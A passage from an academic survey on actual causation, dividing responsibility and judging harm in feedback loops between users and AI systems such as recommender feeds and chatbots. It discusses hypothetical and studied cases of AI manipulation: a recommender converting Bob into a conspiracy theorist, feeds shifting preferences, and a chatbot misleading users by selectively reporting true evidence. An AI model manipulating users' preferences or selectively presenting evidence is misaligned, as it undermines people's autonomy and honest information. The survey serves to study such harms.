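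Carelli and colleagues also point out that cause and effect have no order in endless patterns. Neither "she keeps clicking" nor "the feed keeps recommending" comes before the other. The theory takes the direction of causation from the division into inputs and outputs, which is a serious limitation for a user and a feed. If the user's clicks are the inputs, only her clicks can be causes. The comparison also keeps her other clicks as close as possible to the actual ones, although she might have clicked differently after seeing a different feed. An analyst could swap the roles and treat the recommendations as inputs, but then only the feed's behaviour could be a cause.

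The second condition once had the same weakness as clause (b). Suppose x occurs at every step, and the proposed cause is that x never stops for good. The alternatives are runs in which x eventually stops for good. For each of these, there is a run more similar to the actual one in which x stops one step later. No alternative is therefore the most similar, and a condition on the most similar runs holds vacuously. Finkbeiner and colleagues replaced the condition with a stricter one, which requires that for every run without the cause, there is a run without the effect that is at least as similar to the actual run.

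The first condition also requires the same inputs to guarantee the effect, so if a chatbot picks its words partly at random and might have answered differently, the outcome has no cause under this theory. Finding a cause can also take a lot of computation. Carelli and colleagues prove that the size of a cause can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description, so the method suits small machines much better than a commercial recommender.

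### Decisions that depend on what happened before

In a loop, each side acts on what the other has just done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causality does not adequately account for this. In their framework, several agents act over a fixed number of time steps, so a loop has to be unrolled into a sequence of steps before the framework can be applied. Each agent has an information state, which summarises what it has seen and done, and a policy that selects an action based on that state.

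In the main example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The researchers find this counter-intuitive, since the assassin would have poisoned the water if the bodyguard had protected the wine, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

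A feed can put a user in the bodyguard's position. Suppose diet videos appear under two tags and she can mute only one. She mutes the first, so the feed shows her a diet video under the second. If she had muted the second, it would have used the first. If we hold the feed's choice fixed, her muting is a cause of what she saw, even though nothing she could have done would have prevented it. A platform could use that verdict against any user who tried to resist its feed.

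The new definition starts from a minimal set of actions whose replacement would have prevented the outcome. It then divides the set:

- An action belongs to the cause if the agent would still have been in the same information state when choosing it.
- An action belongs to the contingency if the other changes would have altered that information state.

In the example with the tags, replacing the feed's choice is enough to prevent the outcome, so that choice is the only cause. Suppose instead that a feed shows a diet video on Monday and would otherwise have shown it on Tuesday. Preventing the outcome then requires both cancelling Monday's recommendation and keeping the feed inactive on Tuesday. Monday's recommendation is the cause, and Tuesday's inaction is part of the contingency, because without Monday's recommendation the feed would have been in a different situation on Tuesday.

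Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on simulated rounds of Goofspiel, a card game in which players repeatedly bid against each other. In a version with 12 actions, most games had at least 13 actual causes under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. In most games, the definition also included two or more actions in a cause even though the player would have been in a different information state. Correcting such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method for assigning responsibility. A card game is much simpler than a platform, but these results show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal when agents respond to each other.

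The new definition doesn't change the result for the chain of P and R. Replacing any single link prevents the outcome without changing anything before that link, so every link that is someone's action is still a cause.

### Loops that involve chance

A recommender that adds randomness to its choices might choose differently if the same situation occurred again. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several structural models can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. They choose one family of models for their experiments.

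*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets an equation return several possible values, so the question of what would have happened can remain open. Consider a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. A standard structural model has to contain hidden facts that settle whether treatment would have cured her. In Beckers's model, she might or might not have recovered with treatment. If an equation's inputs are the same in the imagined case as in reality, its result also stays the same, even though the equation allows other values.

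*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) bases a new definition on this. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y might have been different without it in a suitably simplified model. Simplifying means deleting arrows and replacing their influence with chance, as sparingly as possible and without losing any existing dependence. In the Suzy and Billy example, if the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle is deleted, the bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

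In a long chat, we can often say only that the outcome might have been different without a particular message. For example, if a user had not voiced a suspicion, the chatbot might not have supported it. But a test that requires only a possible difference is easy to pass, and it doesn't distinguish a reply that made a delusion slightly more likely from one that made it almost certain.

Both of Beckers's papers require acyclic models, so a conversation has to be unrolled into messages. Their models still closely resemble cyclic ones, because a loop with two solutions also leaves open what would have happened, and "in some solution" in Halpern and Pearl's clause (a) plays the same role as "might". Beckers mentions Joris Mooij's suggestion for connecting the two kinds of model, which is to rewrite an equation with several possible results as an ordinary equation in which a variable depends on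 itself. The theory of cyclic models by Bongers and colleagues already permits such equations.

### A definition without equations

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) keeps the central idea of the Halpern–Pearl definition but drops the equations. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also be minimal. For Suzy's throw, C is the statement that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, which uses the possible worlds most similar to the actual one.

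This definition allows loops, but Halpern and Pass prove that it agrees with the older definition only for acyclic models. It also does not identify what started the loop of P and R. Suppose the feed shows no cooking in the most similar world without the preference, and the preference is absent in the most similar world where the feed shows no cooking. Then each is again a cause of the other.

Even dates do not always prevent this, because the definition allows backtracking, in which earlier events can also differ in the imagined case. Someone might reason that if the user had not been keen on cooking in round 3, she would never have been keen at all, which would make her preference in round 3 a cause of her preference in round 0. Halpern and Pass can rule this out by including the actual background conditions in C. An analyst who unrolls a loop to get a clear order of causes has to do the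 same.

Their definition also raises a choice about which alternatives to compare with, which matters for systems with many settings. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering the right 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because some code he could have entered would have stopped it. If C can only be a combination of simple facts, their definition depends on which code he would have entered, so his running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right one. A feed has at least as many possible rankings as Bob has codes. Almost any ranking is a cause of the harm that follows if one harmless alternative is enough, but many are not if the comparison is with the ranking the platform would otherwise have used.

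## Dividing causal responsibility over time

A test for actual causation determines only whether something was a cause. Every recommendation and click in a chain can pass the test, so it doesn't show how much the system and the user each contributed. Several measures quantify these contributions, and they differ mainly in how they treat the part of an outcome that the two produce together.

### The degree of responsibility

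Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

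These degrees can add up to more than one. The total is 1.83 in the first election and 6 in the second. For the ten trading programs that together make a price collapse, the total is 3.33. Each program's degree is 1/3, because two others would have to stay out before it made the difference.

The total can also be less than one. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's would have, her throw makes the difference only if Billy does not throw, so her degree is 1/2, while his is 0. (Her degree would be 1 if the analyst allowed a contingency in which Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim.)

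So a degree of responsibility is not a share, as Du and Chen (2026) say explicitly. Their system, *Audita*, investigates accidents among AI agents, robots and their human supervisors. It gives each party the highest degree that any of its messages receives, so a party's degree does not grow just because it sends more messages. Under this rule, a user and a feed that sustain each other's behaviour would both have a degree of 1, however many rounds the loop has run.

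Du and Chen also describe how a malicious agent can raise an innocent agent's degree of causal responsibility. The malicious agent issues a harmful command only if it has received a message from the innocent one, and otherwise behaves well. The message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of 1. A feed that shows harmful videos only to people who have clicked on a certain topic would raise its users' degrees in the same way. Because a degree can be raised this way, Du and Chen do not treat a high one as evidence of fault unless the agent also breached a duty.

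Ordinary judgments of responsibility depend on more than the number of changes needed. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) discusses a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot the same man, each fatally. Based on the number of changes needed, each marksman's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In the paper's model of how people judge such cases, responsibility also depends on how important each person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted.

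Counting changes is too coarse for quantities that vary continuously. In the running example, the user's preference p is 2.5. It would drop below 2 if her own interest u fell by just over 0.3, or if the platform's fixed boost v fell by just over 0.6. Either change is enough, so u and v each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for keeping p at 2 or above. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) replaces the count with a distance d, so the degree becomes 1/(1 + d). If d is the size of each change, the degrees are about 0.77 for her interest and 0.63 for the boost. But the comparison makes sense only if one unit of interest is comparable to one unit of boost.

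### Splitting the preference between user and feed

Removing the feed lowers p from 2.5 to 1, a drop of 1.5. Removing the user's own interest lowers it to 0.83, a drop of 1.67. Together the two drops come to 3.17, which is more than the whole preference. Comparing all four cases shows why:

| What is present | Preference p |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Her own interest only | 1 |
| The feed only | 0.83 |
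| Both | 2.5 |

Acting separately, the two would produce a total of 1.83. The remaining 0.67 exists only because the feed follows her own interest and strengthens it. Removing either one also removes this joint part, so adding the two drops counts it twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the double counting. It averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. The user adds 1 if she comes first and 1.67 if she comes second, so her share is 1.33. The feed adds 0.83 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its share is 1.17. The shares add up to 2.5.

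With two parties, the Shapley value always splits the joint part equally. This equal split is an assumption about fairness, and the equations don't support it over other divisions. One could instead assign the whole 0.67 to the platform, because it chose to make the feed follow preferences, or to the user, because the feed amplified an interest she already had.

The result also depends on what counts as a party. If we treat the user's susceptibility to exposure, a, as a third factor, the shares are 1.22 for her own interest and 0.64 each for her susceptibility and the feed. If we then count her susceptibility as part of her contribution, the feed's share falls from 1.17 to 0.64. Many people would resist that conclusion if the platform had sought out susceptible users.

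*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to agents that act over time and under uncertainty. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would still have crashed with probability 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88, which braking could have avoided. They assign the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

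To find what one car adds, the method assumes that any car not yet counted does its best to prevent the crash. This is a reasonable baseline for cars at a junction, but for a feed it would mean a platform that did everything it could to keep the user from liking cooking, which is far more than anyone normally expects.

### A measure for systems that change over time

None of these numbers measures how responsibility develops. *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems* (Stecher and Baumgärtner, 2024) introduces a measure for this purpose, designed with environmental damage in mind. In one of its examples, a mining company pollutes a river, and the fish die weeks later, after a spell of warm water.

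An agent acts once, at time 0. Let xᵃ be the state of the system at a later time t, and x the state it would have had at that time without the action. If chance plays no part, the agent's causal responsibility is

R = |xᵃ − x| / max(xᵃ, x)

The measure multiplies a degree of necessity by a degree of sufficiency. An action is necessary for a state if the state would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if the state had to occur given the action. If chance plays no role, the exact state xᵃ could not have come about in any other way, so Stecher and Baumgärtner set necessity to 1. R then equals the degree of sufficiency, which is the difference the action made divided by the larger of the two states. R is 0 if the action changed nothing, and 1 if exactly one of the two states is zero. The measure assigns the remainder, 1 − R, to "nature".

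When chance matters, the same state might have arisen anyway, so the degree of necessity can be lower than 1:

R = [(Pᵃ − P) / Pᵃ] · |xᵃ − x| / max(xᵃ, x)

Pᵃ is the probability of a state close to the actual one, for example within 10% of it, given the action, and P is the probability without the action. If the action did not raise this probability, R is 0. To find x, the analyst works out which random shocks occurred and reruns the model with the same shocks but without the action.

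Suppose a feed raised a preference from 1 to 2.5, and raised the probability of a preference near 2.5 from 0.1 to 0.4. Necessity is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, sufficiency is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and their product R is 0.45. If the probability had instead risen from 0.6 to 0.9, necessity would be 0.33, because the preference was likely even without the feed. R measures responsibility for what actually happened. Averaging it over everything that might have happened gives the responsibility an agent could expect when deciding whether to act.

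### How responsibility grows and fades

Stecher and Baumgärtner apply the measure to a model of a fish stock that starts at 40 and grows towards a maximum of 80. The figures below follow from their equations with randomness left out.

| Action | Example | R over time |
|---|---|---|
| One-time push | The stock starts at 20 instead of 40 | Falls from 0.5 to 0 |
| Moving the attractor | The maximum drops from 80 to 60 | Rises from 0 to 0.25 |
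| Changing the speed | The growth rate doubles | Rises from 0 to about 0.17, then returns to 0 |
| Push across a threshold | The stock starts at 20 instead of 40, and dies out if it is below 30 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 |

After a one-time push, the stock recovers to 80, the level it would have reached anyway, so the difference disappears. Faster growth only brings the stock to 80 sooner. With a threshold, the same push has a lasting effect, because the stock dies out instead of growing to 80. A continuing action, such as steady fishing, also creates lasting responsibility. Stecher and Baumgärtner generalise these patterns from examples and have not proved them, and they exclude systems that cycle or behave chaotically.

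The same patterns appear in feeds. Suppose the loop between user and feed has settled, and the platform doubles the content for one round, from r = 3 to r = 6. The user's preference is then 4, 3.1 and 2.74 in the next three rounds, instead of staying at 2.5. R falls from 0.38 to 0.19 and then 0.09. Stecher and Baumgärtner suggest that society could set a level below which an influence counts as negligible. If that level were 0.1, the platform's responsibility for this promotion would end in the third round.

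The outcome is different for the feed with only two settings, where a one-round promotion permanently moved a user's preference from 1.5 to 3. R is then 0.5 in every later round. A platform therefore can't show that its responsibility has faded just by showing that a promotion ended long ago. It would also have to show that the loop returned to where it would have been without the promotion.

For the platform's conduct as a whole, R depends on the baseline. It is 0.6 compared with no feed, 0.33 compared with a feed without the fixed boost, and 0.4 compared with an unpersonalised feed. These are the values once the loop has settled. For a new user, all three start at zero:

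| Round | No feed | No fixed boost | No personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

In round 2 the boost has contributed more than personalisation, but from round 3 onwards personalisation has contributed more. Personalisation takes time to have an effect because the feed can only amplify an existing preference. An investigator who looked only at a user's first day might therefore blame the wrong feature.

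### When "nature" is another agent

Stecher and Baumgärtner criticise Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because it can attribute too much or too little responsibility in total. Their own measure always adds up to one, but only because it has a single agent and assigns the remaining responsibility to nature. If that agent is an AI system in a feedback loop with its user, the user is counted as part of nature.

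If we treat the platform as the agent and use no feed as the baseline, the platform receives 0.6 of the responsibility and the user, as part of nature, receives 0.4. If we instead treat the user's own interest as the action, it receives 1.67/2.5 = 0.67 and the feed receives the remaining 0.33. The shares add up to one in each calculation, but the platform has the larger share in the first and the user has it in the second. If we apply the formula to both sides at once, the total is 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27, so over-attribution returns.

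For agents who act one after another, Stecher and Baumgärtner suggest measuring each action against the course set by earlier actions. This assigns the part of the outcome that the actions cause jointly to whoever acts later. The rule works for two factories that open ten years apart, but when an AI system and its user keep responding to each other, neither acts last. Stecher and Baumgärtner leave simultaneous action by several agents to future research.

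The measure also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If we added 1 to every value of p, the change from 1 to 2.5 would become a change from 2 to 3.5, and R would fall from 0.6 to 0.43. Zero fish means the same thing to everyone, but zero interest in cooking is harder to define, and a left-right scale of political opinion has no natural zero. The Shapley division is less sensitive to this because it divides a difference. It gives the same shares on the shifted scale, provided that "no interest of her own" still refers to the same state of mind.

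A feed also changes many tastes at once, while the measure covers one quantity. Stecher and Baumgärtner point out that combining several quantities into one requires a value judgment. Using the measure also requires knowing the model. Ecologists may have usable equations for a fish stock, but few people outside a platform could estimate a and b.

### Causal strength between one state and the next

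In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) analyze networks of interacting parts, such as neurons or logic gates. They unroll any loops over time and ask what in one state caused what in the next. They measure the strength of a link as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which one event raises the probability of another. To find the second event's probability without the first, they average over all possible states with equal weight.

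Suppose a feed shows diet videos only if the user watched one in the previous round and a promotion was running. Only one of the four combinations of these conditions produces diet videos, so their probability is 1/4. The user's viewing alone raises it to 1/2, a causal strength of 1 bit, and so does the promotion alone. Together they raise it to 1, a strength of 2 bits. The method therefore treats the pair as a single, undivided cause. If either condition alone had been enough, each would have a strength of only 0.42 bits, and the method would leave undetermined which one was the cause.

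This method avoids the arbitrary equal split, but it does not help someone who needs to apportion responsibility. It also requires knowing how the network responds to every possible state, which engineers can test in a small circuit but nobody can test in a person. The method works best for a single step. Over longer periods it ignores the states in between, so it would miss much of how a user and a feed had influenced each other.

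### Following one decision through later ones

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a single decision affects an outcome. In its main example, a simulated clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. If the patient had received vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

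The calculation has three steps:

1. Change all later decisions to what they would have been after the different treatment, but let the patient's condition respond as if the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same. This raises the chance of success by 0.374.
2. Let the different treatment affect the patient's condition as well. This adds 0.446.
3. Divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician with the Shapley value.

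About 54% of the effect passes through the patient's condition, 27% through the AI's later advice and 19% through the clinician's later decisions. Any part that requires both changed decisions and a changed condition counts toward step 2, so the order of the steps determines how another overlap is counted.

Such overlaps can be large. The researchers simulated 600 failed treatments and examined 8,728 alternative decisions that would probably have prevented the failure. The sum of the separate effects through the AI and through the clinician differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect.

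The clinician's share fell as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted its advice. This is a reasonable way to describe how an effect is transmitted, but it would be a poor guide to responsibility, because it would also assign no share in the result to a user who watches whatever the feed plays next, even if she could easily have stopped.

The method requires an assumption about how chance works, as does the definition of actual causes in the bodyguard example. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many agents or long histories. The experiments covered only a few dozen steps, fewer than the number of videos a viewer can scroll through in an evening.

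### Loops that leave responsibility unassigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that responsibility cannot be divided satisfactorily in some loops. They prove that in loops of people and AI agents, the agents' individual effects on some outcomes add up to less than the total effect. In the running example they add up to more than the total, but in both cases the individual effects are not shares of it.

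Their main theorem shows that three requirements for dividing responsibility can conflict. Shares must add up to one, only agents who made a causal difference may receive a share, and no share may exceed the probability with which the agent could foresee the outcome. In their model, AI agents become harder to predict as they act more independently and on information that others lack. If Λ is the lowest score for this kind of autonomy among the AI agents in the loop, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. With one user, one chatbot and Λ = 0.7, each can receive at most 0.3 of the responsibility for such an outcome, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. In a loop with n members, the requirements conflict once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n.

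The theorem assumes that the loop settles into a single equilibrium, but its most doubtful premise is that foresight limits a party's share of responsibility. If a driver runs a red light knowing that there is a 5% chance of a crash, and she crashes, few people would say that she is at most 5% responsible. Without that limit, the Shapley value can always divide the whole effect among the parties, although someone still has to choose the parties and the baseline.

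## Judging harm when the user's preferences have changed

A platform can be causally responsible for most of a user's interest in cooking without having harmed her. An outcome harms a person if it is worse for her than some alternative, and people usually judge this by asking what she wants. If a feed has changed what she wants, the outcome may be worse by her earlier preferences but better by her later ones, or the reverse.

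### Two causal definitions of harm

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts formal definitions of harm into two groups. On a counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On a causal account, it harms her if it causes a harm.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action a and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, such as giving a placebo, and let U measure how good a result is for the person. Leaving out background conditions, the harm is

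h = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here y* runs over the outcomes that the default action might have had, and P is the probability of each, given what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. The first treatment harms nobody, because the patients who die would have died anyway. Half of the patients the second kills would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1 if survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. An A/B test of two feeds that compared only averages could miss the same kind of difference.

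Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from actual causes. They score outcomes with a utility function u and choose a default utility d, such as the level the person was entitled to expect. Let o be the actual outcome. The action X = x harms the person if there is an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that

1. u(o) < d, and
2. X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

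The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have had.

The first condition separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A man who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs has not harmed him, because the friend had no reason to expect them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

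The second condition uses Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, which allows other facts to be held fixed. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stopped car, injuring its driver less than the collision would have. If we hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stopped car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. The swerve therefore harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because he would in fact have been worse off without it.

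Freezing facts can also make a decision count as a harm when it does not seem to be one. Richens and colleagues describe a drowning soldier watched by two enemy snipers. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we freeze the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision counts as a harm even though the soldier would have died either way. The example of the bodyguard who had to choose between two drinks raises the same problem for actual causes.

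Both definitions assume acyclic models, so an analyst has to unroll a feedback loop over time before applying them. The analyst can then treat a whole policy, such as a month of recommendations, as the action.

They also need a fixed standard of what is good for the person. In the formula for h, the same utility function U scores both what happened and what would have happened. Beckers and colleagues write that anyone who claims harm must justify both the utility function and the default. The utility function need not be the affected person's own. For example, one might use the parent's utility function to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream. Making preferences part of the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because U must still specify how good it is to be, say, a contented conspiracy theorist.

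### One history with opposite verdicts

Whether a recommender has harmed a user can depend heavily on which of the user's preferences we judge by. Suppose a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it shows him conspiracy content for three steps. He scores the first step with his original outlook and the other two as a conspiracy theorist.

| Standard | Three influencing steps | Leaving him alone | Difference |
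|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | −300 | +30 | −330 |
| Preferences at each moment | +100 | +30 | +70 |
| Final preferences | +300 | −300 | +600 |

In the last row, the converted Bob judges both histories. If we instead judged each history by the preferences Bob has at its end, leaving him alone would score +30 and the difference would be +270.

If the default action is to leave Bob alone, the counterfactual harm is 330 by his initial preferences and zero by the other two standards. The definition by Beckers and colleagues gives the same pattern if the default utility is what Bob would have had if left alone. The events and their causes are the same in every row, so a better theory of causation could not settle the disagreement between the standards.

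### Six candidate standards

Carroll and colleagues compare several standards using invented cases. Besides Bob, two of them are especially useful here:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and once he lives as a poet he hates it.
- Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After a nudge she has more energy and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired.

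The table shows what a system should do if it follows each standard over a long enough period.

| Standard | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
| Preferences at each moment | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Final preferences | Convert | Encourage until the last step | Nudge |
| Natural drift | Leave alone | Encourage | Leave alone |
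| A privileged preference | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Approval by every reachable preference | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

If harm is judged by the user's initial preferences, a system cannot improve its score by changing what the user wants. But Derek's initial preferences favour a life in which he is miserable at every step. The standard can also hold people back. A therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself.

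The standard behind real-time reward is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This standard works well in Derek's case but makes converting Bob acceptable. It also involves adding up scores based on different preferences, which assumes that the original Bob's −100 is as bad as the converted Bob's +100 is good. Economists and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

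The argument for judging harm by the user's final preferences is that people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But the AI's influence may have shaped that hindsight. Bob approves after a single step, so under this standard a manipulation that succeeds completely does no harm.

The natural drift standard assesses harm by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This lets her grow without letting the system choose the direction. The standard fails in Derek's case too, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so it still favours making him a poet. It also excludes any improvement that the person would not have reached unaided, which is what Diana might hope for from a trainer.

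A privileged preference is one that somebody has picked out as correct, such as what the person would want if she were calm and well informed. The argument for privileging some preferences is that some outlooks seem more reliable than others. Many people would trust the original Bob over the converted one, and the energetic Diana over the tired one. But Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and Diana the same scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. Protecting Bob while nudging Diana requires a moral judgment from outside the model, and Diana might reasonably call the result paternalistic.

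The last standard avoids choosing between preferences. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score under preference θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. No version of the person then loses compared with having no system. The drawback is that tired Diana can veto every nudge. Inaction itself always passes, because the test compares it with itself, even though energetic Diana would score it at −100 per step. As a test of harm, this standard would condemn almost any trainer whose clients complain at the start.

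### Earlier selves, later selves and sour grapes

Derek's case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and raises the question of whether a desire still counts once the person has lost it. Carroll and colleagues describe Parfit's present-aim theory as basing rational action on a person's present aims, without special weight for future ones, and compare it to judging by initial preferences. Under his self-interest theory, a person should do what is best for her in the long run, even against her present desires, but the theory doesn't settle what "best" means when her desires change. Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment. A court looking at Bob's feed is outside his life but still has to decide whose evaluations count.

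When Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, he expected that parenthood might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified decision-maker. His theory takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. With the scores in Bob's case, this makes conversion worse than leaving him alone if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight, and better if he has less.

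The theory therefore needs a way to set the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to the present one, which favours the original Bob before the conversion and the converted Bob afterwards. Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans. The theory also concerns a person's own choices. An adoptive parent chooses to create a new self, but the recommender changed Bob without asking him, which is a reason to doubt that the converted Bob's preferences should count at all.

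Some preferences change because people adjust to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster examined these "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Carroll and colleagues describe these changes as unintentional. Suppose a viewer loves chess, but her app has few chess videos and she gradually stops wanting them. The feed now fully satisfies her preferences, but only because she has given up on something she valued. Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the feed is good for her.

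Other accounts of well-being do not depend on preferences. On a hedonist account, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains, so Derek is worse off as a poet regardless of what he once wanted. On an objective-list account, certain things are good for everyone, such as health, friendship and knowledge, so Bob loses something when he comes to believe false theories, even if he enjoys them. Under both accounts, the standard for judging harm stays the same when the user's mind changes. However, someone has to defend the objective list, possibly against the person it is meant to protect.

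### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to ask whether the influence was legitimate, without first deciding which preferences were better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it is an attempt to undermine a person's ability to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or behaviour is bad for her. If the recommender tricked Bob, it wronged him by doing so, even though he was later content.

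Deception is the clearest sign of a bad process, but a rule against false statements is too narrow. In the simulated conversations about vaccines, a chatbot that reported only true evidence could still mislead users by choosing which evidence to report. Manipulation also doesn't have to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, side with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works.

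Their own proposal relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that brought about that change would be welcome. It might not be welcome if it strengthened a guilty pleasure, such as someone's enjoyment of a film she wishes she didn't like. People can also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone might be glad to learn to love opera by listening to it, but object if an app made her love it by exploiting her loneliness.

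Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could describe its likely effect on the user's preferences and ask for consent before showing an item, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The platform would have to predict its effect on each user, but the experiments on X measured only average effects across large groups. In a feedback loop, a viewer can also agree to every video she watches without agreeing to the tastes she will have after a year.

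Higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but not fixed. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change them first and then change the ordinary preferences with the user's apparent approval. Carroll and colleagues report an argument by the economist David George that one can still assess a person's welfare as long as the two levels do not change together. That condition may fail in Bob's case, because the converted Bob wants conspiracy content even for times when he might no longer believe in it. If both levels have changed, an assessor must choose between the earlier and later higher-order preferences, which brings back the original problem. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

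#### Process standards in use

Researchers already apply process standards to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "value judgment distortion", in which a chatbot changes a user's moral judgments in ways that do not reflect her authentic values. For example, the chatbot may give a confident moral verdict that she adopts without thinking critically. Whether she thought critically is a process standard, but appealing to her "authentic values" privileges some of her preferences over others.

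*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) avoids that difficulty by using the values the user has stated. Under its scoring guide, an assistant loses five points for directly pressuring the user to abandon a stated value, and three for steering her away from it with subtle tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments.

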